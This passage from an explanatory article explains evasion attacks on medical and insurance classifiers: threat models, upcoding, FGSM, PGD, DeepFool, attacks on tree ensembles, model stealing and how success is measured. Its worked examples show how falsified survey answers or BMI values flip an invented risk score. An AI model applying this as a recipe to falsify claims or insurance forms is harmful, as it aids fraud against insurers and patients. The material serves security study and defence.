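# Evading health classifiers by altering medical or survey features

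## Who alters health data, and what counts as evading a classifier

A health classifier is a model that uses recorded information to assign a person to a health-related class, such as "high risk of diabetes" or "not eligible for treatment". Each item of that information, such as a survey answer, a blood pressure reading, a laboratory value or a diagnosis code, is a feature. Changing a feature can sometimes change the class. In an evasion attack, someone deliberately alters the input to an already trained model to get the class they want. In this technical sense, "attacker" covers patients, applicants, doctors and billing staff as well as criminals.

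The study of such attacks began outside medicine. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019, in *Science*) dates the first formal description to 2004, in work on how spammers got messages past email filters. A decade later, computer scientists found that image-recognition networks fail on pictures with changes too slight for a person to notice, and images came to dominate the subject. Researchers call an altered input that the model gets wrong an adversarial example. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) connects the earlier work on the security of older, simpler algorithms to the work on deep networks. Altered questionnaires and billing codes have more in common with spam than with altered pictures, because the changes have to get past the classifier but don't have to be invisible to people.

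### From features to a decision

Most classifiers for this kind of data use a function f to turn the features x = (x₁, …, xₘ) into a score between 0 and 1, then assign the positive class, F(x) = 1, when f(x) exceeds a decision threshold t. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) use this form with t = 1/2 in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. Their data are not medical, but their definitions apply to any record whose columns hold different kinds of information, such as age, salary and marital status.

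A hypothetical insurer's model adds 0.05 for each year of age, 0.6 for current smoking and 0.02 for each point of systolic blood pressure above 120, then subtracts 4. It converts the total z into a score with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A 60-year-old smoker with a pressure of 145 has z = 3.0 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 4 = 0.1, which gives a score of 0.525. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the decision is "high risk". If someone enters 130 on the form instead of 145, z falls to −0.2 and the score to 0.450, and the decision becomes "standard risk".

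The attacker alters the record before the model scores it. In the notation of Kireev and colleagues, the attacker starts from a record x, submits an altered record x*, and succeeds if F(x*) is the class they want. The altered record has to be feasible, meaning that it could exist. For example, a blood pressure cannot be negative, and a form with tick-boxes accepts only the listed answers. The attacker doesn't change the model's weights, threshold or software, so they need no access to the model beyond being able to send it data, and in health care a great many people can do that.

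### Evasion and poisoning

Poisoning is a different attack with a similar aim. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, distinguishes it from evasion by when the attacker acts. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by inserting or modifying records, or by changing their labels, the model's parameters or the code, producing a faulty model. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the records given to a sound model after deployment. Poisoned training data can therefore lead to wrong decisions about people who never altered anything, whereas evasion affects only the altered record.

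One record can be part of both evasion and poisoning. A hospital that exaggerates diagnoses on this year's claims to get them past an insurer's payment model is evading that model. If the insurer then trains next year's model on those claims, the exaggerations become part of the new model's baseline for normal claims, although nobody set out to corrupt it. A defender has to protect the training set against poisoning but deal with evasion in each new record as it arrives. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* covers poisoning in medical AI, with eight constructed attack scenarios.

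### Five questions about the attacker

A threat model states what an attacker wants and can do. For health records, five questions cover most of it: who alters the record, which decision they want, what they know about the model, which features they can change, and what they must spend or give up to make a change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, argues that anyone who cites security as the reason for studying an attack should supply at least one realistic case that motivates it.

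An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, such as the weights in the example above, and can calculate which change will work. With only black-box access, the attacker has to submit records and observe the model's output. A feature is mutable if the attacker can change or misreport it, which depends on the attacker and the situation as well as the feature. For example, an applicant can misstate a blood pressure on a web form, but not one that a nurse measures and sends directly to the insurer.

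| | Applicant filling in a health questionnaire | Provider choosing billing codes | Outsider tampering with stored records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision wanted | "Low risk" for insurance, "high need" for a benefit | Approval and higher payment, without a fraud flag | Whatever pays the outsider or harms a chosen patient |
| Knowledge of the model | The questions, and the full rule if the insurer publishes it | Past approvals and denials | Anything from none to white-box, depending on what the break-in exposes |
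| Mutable features | Self-reported answers, such as smoking or family history | Choice and combination of codes, wording of notes | Any field within reach, including laboratory values |
| Cost of a change | Little effort, plus the risk of losing the cover later | Staff and software, plus the risk of audit or prosecution | The break-in, criminal liability, and the risk that another copy gives the change away |

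Only the provider's column describes a practice that the medical literature documents at length. The other two apply NIST's general categories to plausible cases.

The applicant's position is the simplest. In the invented example, age is hard to misstate if the insurer checks identity documents, but a false "no" to the smoking question lowers z by 0.6 and brings the score down to 0.378. Someone with a published scoring sheet could work that out by hand and would have full white-box access. Most applicants have less access, but they can guess that smoking counts against them, and for a single obvious feature, guessing the direction is enough. The same person might later want the opposite class from another model when applying for disability support.

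A provider is a doctor, clinic or hospital that bills for care. *The Paradox of Coding* (Landon and Mechanic, 2017) explains that the claims providers send to insurers generally contain one code for the service and a series of codes for the conditions that prompted it. Several codes may fit the same visit. Samuel Finlayson, the lead author of the Science article, published *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) alongside it. He reports there that most clinicians he speaks with feel they get no formal feedback on why an insurer denied a claim, and that billers find profitable combinations of codes by guessing and checking. He says hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on the billing process.

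A biller has only limited black-box access, because they see just approval or denial and their claims have to correspond to real visits. Kireev and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit any record and see its score f(x), and who can therefore tell whether even a failed attempt came closer to succeeding. An experiment with unlimited queries and numerical scores thus tests an attacker who is better equipped than a billing office working by hand. Software that pooled the outcomes of many thousands of claims would narrow the gap, and Finlayson writes that some providers are already investing in software to optimise their billing more explicitly.

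When an outsider breaks into a database and alters a record, only the alteration is evasion. The break-in is ordinary hacking, because NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. An outsider who can write to the database may also be able to overwrite the decision, and would then have no need to fool a model. Evasion makes sense for someone who can reach the inputs but not the outputs. Finlayson's FAQ says it is possible in theory but not particularly likely that people will hack diagnostic systems to hurt patients. It points out that methods for hacking pacemakers have existed for more than a decade, with little sign of anyone wanting to use them.

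Companies that run drug trials could also gain from altered measurements, and so could insurers, who save money when a classifier gives a negative result. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that the Science article takes the insurer's point of view by treating the provider as the likely attacker and largely neglecting the insurer. The objection is fair because, although the article mentions that payers seek to minimise reimbursement, its worked cases are about doctors, billing teams and companies seeking product approval.

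### Four histories behind the same number

Suppose an earlier record shows a blood pressure of 145 and the record that reaches the insurer shows 130. The applicant may have typed a false number, or may have taken medication for six months and now actually have a pressure of 130. A clinic may have taken three readings, 145, 138 and 130, and passed on the lowest because the form asked only for "a recent reading". The cuff may also have been the wrong size. The score is 0.450 in every case because the model receives only the number, not its source.

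A prediction is wrong if it doesn't match the person's true class. A false answer doesn't change the person's health, so if "high risk" was correct before the lie, "standard risk" is incorrect after it. Successful treatment changes both the person and the record, so the new prediction can be as accurate as the old one, and a classifier that responds to it is working properly. Some cases are less clear, such as a tablet taken on the morning of the examination that gives a genuine reading of 130 but does little for the risk over the next ten years. Measurement error can mislead the model as badly as a lie, but nobody introduces it to cross the threshold. Across many records, honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, while an attacker's changes fall mostly on the side that benefits the attacker. This pattern can't distinguish a mistake from an attack in a single record.

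It is hardest to decide whether a favourable description counts as evasion. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues give an example from the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association. The site advised providers not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, since insurers were likely to refuse that combination, and to bill instead for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension. Every code on the resulting claim is true, but the claim omits another true code. Whether the insurer's model has made a mistake depends on what it predicts. A class like "has diabetes" can be checked against the patient's body, but "eligible for payment" depends on the terms of the policy, which the two parties may read differently.

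Such cases are common in billing data. Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, than the patient's condition supports, but studies of hospital payment often use the word for any shift towards better-paid codes. Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, note that upcoding is sometimes fraud and sometimes accurately reflects how ill the patients are. *Data mining application to healthcare fraud detection* attributes upcoding in public hospitals more to coders' unintentional errors, but accepts that private hospitals may do it for profit. The altered record could be identical in all of these situations.

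Even plainly false data can produce a correct prediction. With two classes, a change that flips the decision while the truth stays fixed makes either a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Slee calls the second case a workaround, in which someone enters data crafted to correct the system's mistake. He cites research on welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter client data in ways that brought an automated system's decisions closer to their own reading of clients' needs and the law. Telling a workaround from an adversarial example, which makes a right answer wrong, requires knowing the true class. Every record in a laboratory has a known label, but in a clinic the true class is often unknown.

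Kireev and colleagues deal with this by not requiring the altered record x* to keep the true class of x. They count any feasible record that the attacker can afford as a valid threat. This definition suits a defender who worries about losing money. It also makes experiments possible, since their formula scores an attack as successful whenever F(x*) differs from y, the label of the original record. But holding y fixed assumes that the person has not changed, which fits a lie about blood pressure but not six months of treatment. A simulation that lowers a blood pressure from 145 to 130 and counts the new prediction as an error therefore assumes that the new value is a lie.

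### Why researchers expected attacks in medicine

The case for medicine as a likely target comes mainly from two publications by Finlayson and his co-authors. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019), a preprint that first appeared in April 2018, combined image experiments with an argument about the American health economy. The team trained three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs (91.0 per cent accuracy on unaltered test images), collapsed lungs in chest X-rays (94.9 per cent) and melanoma in skin photographs (87.6 per cent). They then added noise to the images that a person could not see. With white-box access, accuracy fell to zero on all three. Noise computed on a separately trained model of the same design and then transferred reduced accuracy to 0.01 per cent on the retinal photographs, 15.1 per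 cent on the X-rays and 37.9 per cent on the skin photographs.

Their argument starts with financial incentives. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate that they cite puts medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Payment often depends on diagnostic codes, so providers gain from codes that pay more, and insurers spend millions on finding codes that the facts do not justify. They also argue from ambiguity. Specialists disagree about borderline cases, so an expert reviewer would find little to object to if an attacker altered only those. Finlayson made the same connection when telling the reporters Metz and Smith (2019) that high-stakes decisions can "swing on very subtle bits of information". The preprint adds that any weaknesses will last because hospitals are slow to replace software. As late as 2013, most hospitals still used a coding scheme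 from 1978.

By the time of the Science article, the emphasis had moved from images to claims. Finlayson explains in his FAQ that most machine learning in the health industry was not used for diagnosis, and that he could find no insurer or regulator using image recognition for approvals. He says insurers were using machine learning internally for first-pass approval or denial of claims, and that providers who tailored their claims to these systems were the best existing example of adversarial behaviour. The article shows a list of codes marked "denied" beside one marked "approved", in which component diagnoses replace metabolic syndrome. It also describes a hypothetical doctor who, certain that a patient needs an opioid, types algorithmically chosen codes or phrases into the record to get past an insurer's risk score.

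The authors offer the code lists as an illustration of how an attack might go, and the opioid case as a hypothetical. They ran no claims classifier, altered no claims and measured no success rate. They state that cutting-edge attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context", though cruder practices are extremely common. Whether upcoding already counts as an attack depends partly on how the word is defined. The preprint says it "arguably" does, and Finlayson grants in the FAQ that it would be a fairly boring attack from a technical point of view.

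The evidence for motive is much better than the evidence for technique. Providers do shape their codes to influence payment, which is the kind of realistic case Gilmer and colleagues asked for. The use of software to search for a combination of codes that a model will accept was a forecast. The image results support that forecast only weakly, because an attacker can change many thousands of pixels in an image by invisible amounts, whereas a claim has a handful of codes, each either present or absent.

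Asked whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, Finlayson answers "Nowhere close!" and lists problems he thinks of first, such as models being used on patients unlike those they were trained on. He advises asking of each system whether the people who send in the data want something different from the people who run the model, and he expects that in many settings they do not. A hospital that scores its own inpatients for risk of infection has little reason to falsify their temperatures, but it may have a reason to alter the data it sends an insurer when billing for their care.

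## Theory: why a small change can flip a prediction

In the insurance example, the applicant's total was 0.1 above the cut-off, and the false blood pressure lowered the total by 0.3. Whether a change flips a simple model's prediction depends on how far the record is from the cut-off and how much the altered feature counts. The same reasoning extends to neural networks and decision trees, with some complications.

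### Distance to the boundary

A linear model computes a score s = w·x + b by multiplying each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adding up the products and adding a constant b. The decision changes at s = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5 if the model converts the score with the logistic function. The records that score zero make up the decision boundary, which is a line for two features and a plane for three.

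An attacker who adds δ to the record changes the score s by w·δ, so the record reaches the boundary when w·δ = −s. Many values of δ satisfy this equation, and which is smallest depends on how we measure size.

Euclidean distance, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ is parallel to w. A change that reaches the boundary must therefore have length at least |s|/‖w‖₂. The change δ = −s·w/‖w‖₂² has exactly this length and moves each feature in proportion to its weight. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack on neural networks from this formula.

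Suppose instead that every feature may move by up to ε. The attacker does best by moving each one the full ε in whichever direction pushes the score toward the boundary, which shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|), or ε‖w‖₁. The smallest ε that reaches the boundary is |s|/‖w‖₁.

Changing a yes/no answer in a linear model adds its whole weight to the score or removes it, because the answer can't move by a small ε. To flip a positive prediction with the fewest changes, the attacker starts with the change that lowers the score most and continues in descending order until the score is no longer positive. No other set of k changes can lower the score further, because each answer contributes the same amount whatever the other answers are. The fewest changes may not be the safest for the attacker, if some answers are riskier to falsify than others.

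The model's probability is a poor guide to any of these distances. If we multiply all the weights and the constant by ten, a score of 0.16 becomes 1.6 and the probability rises from 0.54 to 0.83, but the boundary does not move.

### A worked risk score

The following model is invented, and its weights come from no study. It predicts a disease from body mass index (BMI), age, and two yes/no answers about high blood pressure (hypertension) and poor self-rated health:

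log-odds = −6 + 0.08·BMI + 0.04·age + 0.9·hypertension + 0.7·poor self-rated health

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and the clinic flags anyone whose log-odds are above 0. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. Person A is 52 years old with a BMI of 31, and Person B is 60 with a BMI of 38. Each truthfully answers yes to both questions.

| Record submitted | Person A: log-odds (probability) | Person B: log-odds (probability) |
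|---|---|---|
| True answers | 0.16 (0.54) | 1.04 (0.74) |
| Self-rated health changed to "no" | −0.54 (0.37) | 0.34 (0.58) |
| Hypertension changed to "no" | −0.74 (0.32) | 0.14 (0.53) |
| Both answers changed | −1.44 (0.19) | −0.56 (0.36) |
| BMI three units lower | −0.08 (0.48) | 0.80 (0.69) |

A can escape the flag with either false answer, but B needs both. At a height of 1.75 m, A could also escape it by understating their weight by about 9 kg (three BMI units), but B would have to understate theirs by about 40 kg (13 units). B could instead deny hypertension and report a BMI two units lower, which gives a score of −0.02.

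For A, ‖w‖₂ is about 1.14, so the Euclidean formula puts the boundary only 0.14 away. Reaching it means lowering the hypertension answer from 1 to 0.89 and the self-rated health answer from 1 to 0.91, with almost no change to BMI or age. This change is unrealistic because a form wouldn't accept a fractional answer to a yes-or-no question. The formula also depends on the units. If the modeller recorded BMI in tens, its weight would be 0.8, and the smallest Euclidean change would rely on BMI nearly as much as on hypertension, although the people and the decisions would be the same.

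A's prediction is easy to flip because its margin of 0.16 is smaller than the weight of a single answer. Moving the threshold would make other people's predictions just as easy to flip. Predictions that one answer can flip are more common when a few features have most of the weight. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, compared two linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s with the same 1.5 per cent error. The one trained with an L1 penalty, which favours a few large weights, could be fooled with significantly smaller changes. A short risk score with a handful of heavily weighted questions is an extreme case of this concentration.

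### Why many small effects add up

Image classifiers usually fail instead because an attacker can change every pixel at once, and the small effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated the total effect for a linear score. If there are n features with weights of average size m, and each feature moves by ε in the most damaging direction, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of features even when ε stays the same. They tested this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 784 pixels. Moving every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

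The changes have to be coordinated. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise has no effect on the score on average, because its parts tend to cancel. With equal weights and independent errors of size ε, the typical shift is εm√n. A coordinated attack therefore shifts the score √n times as far as typical random error, which is 28 times as far for 784 features but only twice as far for four. So a model with hundreds of inputs can tolerate ordinary measurement error and still fail under attack, whereas on a four-question form an unlucky set of honest mistakes can shift the score almost as much as deliberate changes.

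Weights usually shrink when a modeller adds features, so a long record is not necessarily fragile. If they shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of features, the attacker gains nothing from the extra features. If they shrink as 1/√n, which keeps the normal spread of scores constant when the features are unrelated, the shift an attacker can cause in the score still grows as √n.

This argument barely applies to short questionnaires. Goodfellow and colleagues say that it needs an input with "sufficient dimensionality". Changing all four features of the invented score by 0.01 shifts the score by 0.017, about a tenth of A's margin, and two of those features can't change by 0.01. The argument is stronger for an intensive-care record of six vital signs taken hourly for two days, which contains 288 numbers.

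Distance is also harder to measure meaningfully when answers are discrete. Modellers often encode a multiple-choice answer as a row of zeros with a single 1, so switching from the second option to the first turns [0,1,0] into [1,0,0]. The Euclidean distance between these is √2, however similar the two options are. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that a distance limit therefore either severely restricts changes of category or allows disproportionately large changes to the numerical features. Kantchelian and colleagues observe that a limit on the largest single change is useless for yes/no answers, since that change is 1 whether the attacker alters one answer or fifty.

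The calculation must leave out any features the attacker cannot change. Suppose the clinic measures blood pressure and BMI itself and takes the age from an identity document. B can then misreport only self-rated health, which lowers B's score to 0.34, still high enough to be flagged. For a linear model, this subtraction is a certificate, a proof that no alteration within the stated limits can succeed. A remains vulnerable under the same rules, because misreporting self-rated health lowers the score by 0.7, more than the 0.16 needed to remove A's flag.

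*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of constraint on an altered record: which features the attacker can change, each feature's bounds, each feature's type, and the relations between features. Its example of a relation comes from credit scoring, where the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total. Similarly, in a medical record, age at diagnosis cannot exceed current age. Methods designed for images ignore such rules. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack without constraints put values as high as 247,739 into the encoding of a "State" field, where a valid record has a single 1 and the rest zeros.

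### Neural networks and the gradient

A neural network passes the features through several layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions, so no single set of weights describes how its score responds to a change. Near a given record x, however, the gradient ∇s(x) can serve as the weights. It lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases slightly, so for a small change δ the new score is approximately s(x) + ∇s(x)·δ. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient and use it in place of w in the distance formulas, which then become approximations.

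The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses one gradient. The attacker chooses a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the true label y, and computes its gradient with respect to the features. They keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and move every feature by ε in that direction:

x* = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

For logistic regression this is the most damaging change possible within the limit, because the best direction is the same everywhere. In a network the best direction can change on the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it as follows:

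1. Start at a random point within ε of the original record.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each feature by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If a feature has moved further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the best result.

A small invented model shows the difference. Let u and v be two rescaled measurements, both 0 in the original record, and let the score be s = 0.5 + 0.5u + 0.1v + 0.6uv. Each measurement may move by up to 1, and the attacker wants a negative score. At the start, lowering either measurement lowers the score, so FGSM moves both to −1. The score is still 0.5 there, because the uv term adds back the 0.6 that the u and v terms subtract.

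With PGD, starting for simplicity from the original record and taking steps of 0.25, the attacker first moves to (−0.25, −0.25). Based on the gradient there, the attacker then increases v, moving to (−0.5, 0), (−0.75, 0.25) and (−1, 0.5). At the last point, the score is −0.25 and the prediction has flipped. A fifth step would take u to −1.25, and the projection would return it to −1.

A failed PGD attack doesn't prove that a prediction is safe. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjecture that no other gradient-based method would do much better. But they accept that there could be isolated points with a much higher loss that PGD didn't find.

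*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bounded attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which increase the model's error as much as they can within a fixed limit on the change, from unbounded attacks, which look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool is an unbounded attack in which the attacker applies the linear formula to the gradient at the current point, moves to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes were, on average, about a fifth the size of FGSM's, but the method does not guarantee the smallest change. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that its changes are typically larger than necessary.

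Researchers dispute how far the linear argument explains the weakness of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the underlying assumption that an input and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region of the network. It found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This is evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't make the attack less effective, since FGSM only needs the gradient to point roughly the right way.

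All these methods produce fractional answers to yes/no questions. Rounding the answers to permitted values can undo the attack, so an attacker has to recheck the score.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts a record by a series of comparisons, such as "is BMI below 30?", until the record reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a number. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) covers the two popular types of model that combine many such trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. In the tree ensembles that Kantchelian and colleagues analyse, the score is the sum of the values at the leaves the record reaches.

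In an invented example, a model sums the contributions of three trees. The first contributes −0.4 if BMI is below 30 and +0.5 otherwise. The second contributes +0.3 for hypertension and −0.3 without it. The third contributes −0.2 below age 55 and +0.3 from 55 on. Person A is under 55 and has hypertension and a BMI of 31, so they score 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the clinic flags them. Lowering A's BMI to 30.1 doesn't change the score, but lowering it to 29.9 reduces the score by 0.9 to −0.3, which removes the flag. In the linear model, the same 0.2 drop in BMI reduced the score by only 0.016.

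The gradient doesn't help with tree ensembles because it is zero everywhere except at the splits. Kantchelian and colleagues use two other methods. The faster one tries every possible change to a single feature, keeps the one that moves the score most, and repeats until the class flips. It can fail when two changes work only together. For example, if a tree lowers the score only for people with a BMI below 30 and no hypertension, changing just one of these features won't lower the score from that tree for someone with a BMI of 35 and hypertension.

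The slower method finds the smallest successful change exactly, by converting the trees into a system of equations and inequalities with yes/no unknowns and running a standard solver on it. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The solver found the smallest changes for ordinary boosted trees and random forests, but had not finished after a day on a boosted model trained to resist attack. Boosted trees and random forests had error rates of 0.25 per cent or less on ordinary test images, but in attacks on 100 images of 2s and 6s, they were the easiest models to fool by every measure of distance. Tree models are highly non-linear, so linearity can't be the only cause of fragility.

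The ranking may not hold for medical data. The team chose digits partly because pixels can vary independently, whereas diagnoses and laboratory values often cannot. But a small change can still flip a prediction if a split lies close to the patient's value. An attacker who knows where the splits are can cross one by changing a patient's weight by less than a bathroom scale's error.

### Attackers who cannot see the model

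Patients and billers rarely know a model's weights, but they can calculate them if the system returns precise probabilities. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) note that a logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknowns, the weights and the constant. Each probability gives one linear equation, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, so d + 1 suitably varied queries are enough. The invented risk score would take five queries. For Person A's record, the model returns 0.5399, or log-odds of 0.16. With a BMI of 30 instead of 31, it returns 0.5200, or log-odds of 0.08. The difference, 0.08, is the weight of BMI.

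Tramèr and colleagues tested their methods for copying models on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained there. They copied a logistic regression with 1,485 queries and a decision tree for credit decisions with 1,150. When a service returned only the predicted class, they could still copy models almost perfectly, but some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries.

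An attacker who sees only the predicted class can flip one record without copying the model. Suppose the risk score is available online, and the attacker finds that a BMI of 38 produces a flag and a BMI of 20 does not. The boundary must lie between them. The attacker tries 29, which produces a flag, and then 24.5, which does not. Each attempt halves the gap, and after eight attempts the attacker knows the boundary, which is at 25, to within 0.1.

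Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, apply this idea to whole records. They alter the features more and more until the class changes, repeatedly halve the distance to find the boundary, and then move features back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each move only if the class stays changed. They report success rates above 90 per cent with few queries per record. However, they choose which features to alter using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Estimating these normally means running a model on many variants of a record, and their formula for the number of queries excludes those runs.

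An attacker can also practise on a substitute, a model of their own that does the same task. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a record altered to fool one model also fools another, as happened with the retinal photographs of Finlayson and colleagues. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) started with 100 images of handwritten digits. They had the target model label the images, trained a substitute on those labels, and used the substitute's gradient to create new images for the target to label. After 800 queries, they used FGSM on the substitute to create adversarial images and sent these to the target. A target model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19 per cent of them, and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94 per cent.

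Transfer depends heavily on the pair of models. In a separate comparison, Papernot and colleagues altered images to fool a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42 per cent of them. A neural network misclassified between 0.82 and 38.27 per cent, depending on which kind of model they had altered the images to fool. They also found decision trees hard to imitate. Substitute models trained on a tree's predictions matched them on 34 to 63 per cent of test images.

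In health data, the direction of an effect should transfer between models more reliably than its size. In almost any model of diabetes risk, a high BMI and hypertension will raise a patient's score. Suppose an attacker's substitute for the invented score has the formula −6.2 + 0.07·BMI + 0.05·age + 1.1·hypertension + 0.5·poor self-rated health. It gives A 0.17 and B 1.06, very close to the real scores. On the substitute, denying hypertension clears both patients, lowering A to −0.93 and B to −0.04. On the real model, the change clears A, but B still scores 0.14, so the clinic still flags B.

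## How evasion is measured

The attack success rate is the fraction of records on which an attack works. It was one out of two in the last example, but researchers measure it over hundreds or thousands of records. The rate means little unless they also state which records they counted, how much they allowed the features to change, and whether the altered records could belong to a real patient.

Studies often report three other measures. Robust accuracy is the share of all records that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one up to a set limit. The smallest successful change is the least alteration that flips a record's prediction, and researchers usually report its average or median across records. The number of queries is how many records an attacker with only black-box access must submit to the model before finding one that evades it.

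### Which records to count

Suppose a model classifies 160 of 200 test records correctly. An attack turns 120 of those correct predictions into errors and leaves alone the 40 records the model already gets wrong. A second attack changes no predictions.

| Measure | Working attack | Useless attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the attack, out of all records | 160/200 = 80% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Newly wrong, out of records first classified correctly | 120/160 = 75% | 0/160 = 0% |
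| Newly wrong, out of all records | 120/200 = 60% | 0/200 = 0% |
| Robust accuracy | 40/200 = 20% | 160/200 = 80% |

By the first measure, the useless attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time. He and colleagues use this measure in their benchmark, where the weakest model gets 36 per cent of its records wrong before any attack. As a baseline, they also added random noise to records, which had a success rate of up to 65.9 per cent. Without the model's original error rate, a reader can't tell how many of those errors the noise caused.

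The first measure can also make a complete success look partial. An attack that flips every prediction also corrects the model's errors, so the share of wrong predictions afterwards equals the original accuracy. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on three models trained on a diabetes dataset with 768 records and eight numerical features. The models' accuracy was between 75.3 and 76.6 per cent. The success rate was close to this, between 71.9 and 78.1 per cent, in 14 of the 15 combinations of attack and model, so those attacks may have flipped nearly every prediction.

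The remaining combination was the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for a small change that fools the model, against a linear support vector classifier. Its success rate was 25.8 per cent, close to the classifier's original error rate of 23.4 per cent. The pattern was the same for this classifier on the study's other four datasets. On breast cancer data, for example, the classifier's accuracy was 97.4 per cent, and the success rates were 98.4 per cent for DeepFool and 4.7 per cent for C&W. The most likely explanation is that DeepFool flipped almost every prediction and C&W almost none.

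Both studies count any wrong prediction as a success, but a real attacker wants a particular class. An insurance applicant gains nothing by turning "standard risk" into "high risk". The sensible denominator for applicants' success rate is the number whom the model correctly classifies as high risk, since only they can gain by lying to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### How large a change is

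Person A could escape the flag by reporting a BMI three units lower or by denying poor health. Each lie alters one feature, so the two are equal when measured by the number of features changed. Measured by Euclidean distance in the form's units, the BMI lie is a change of 3 and the health lie a change of 1. Suppose that BMI has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6 among the clinic's patients, and that 15 per cent of them report poor health, which gives that answer a standard deviation of 0.36. Dividing each change by its feature's standard deviation gives 0.5 for the BMI lie and 2.8 for the health lie, so the health lie is much larger by this measure.

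If A tells both lies, the maximum distance stays at 3 in the form's units, while the Euclidean distance rises only slightly, to 3.2.

None of these measures allows for features that rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance does. For a change δ it is √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how closely each pair moves together. For two features with correlation r, and changes of a and b standard deviations, this becomes:

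√((a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²))

Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8. Lowering both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. Lowering one and raising the other by the same amount gives 3.16, because few patients differ from one another in that way. The Euclidean distance, measured in standard deviations, is 1.41 in both cases.

In the imperceptibility study, He and colleagues use four measures to judge how easily someone could notice an attack. They call the number of altered features sparsity, the ordinary distance proximity, and the Mahalanobis distance deviation. The fourth, sensitivity, adds up the changes after dividing each by its feature's standard deviation, because a two-degree change in body temperature stands out more than a two-point change in blood pressure. They also examine individual cases to judge whether an attack preserves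 features that cannot change, such as date of birth, whether values stay within practical limits, and whether related features still agree.

### A benchmark with one medical dataset

For *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues applied the four numerical measures to five white-box attacks on four models and eleven datasets. The attacks were DeepFool, C&W, FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. The last three limit the maximum distance. The models were logistic regression, a simple neural network and two transformers (networks that weigh features against one another). The only medical dataset has 569 breast cancer records with 30 numerical features. The team kept 114 of these records for testing, and the models classified between 90.4 and 97.4 per cent of them correctly.

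The team rescaled every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and tried budgets up to 1. They chose the budget at which attack success most often stopped rising, which was 0.3 for FGSM, PGD and BIM. That budget is large enough to allow a 42-point change in systolic blood pressure if readings in the data range from 80 to 220.

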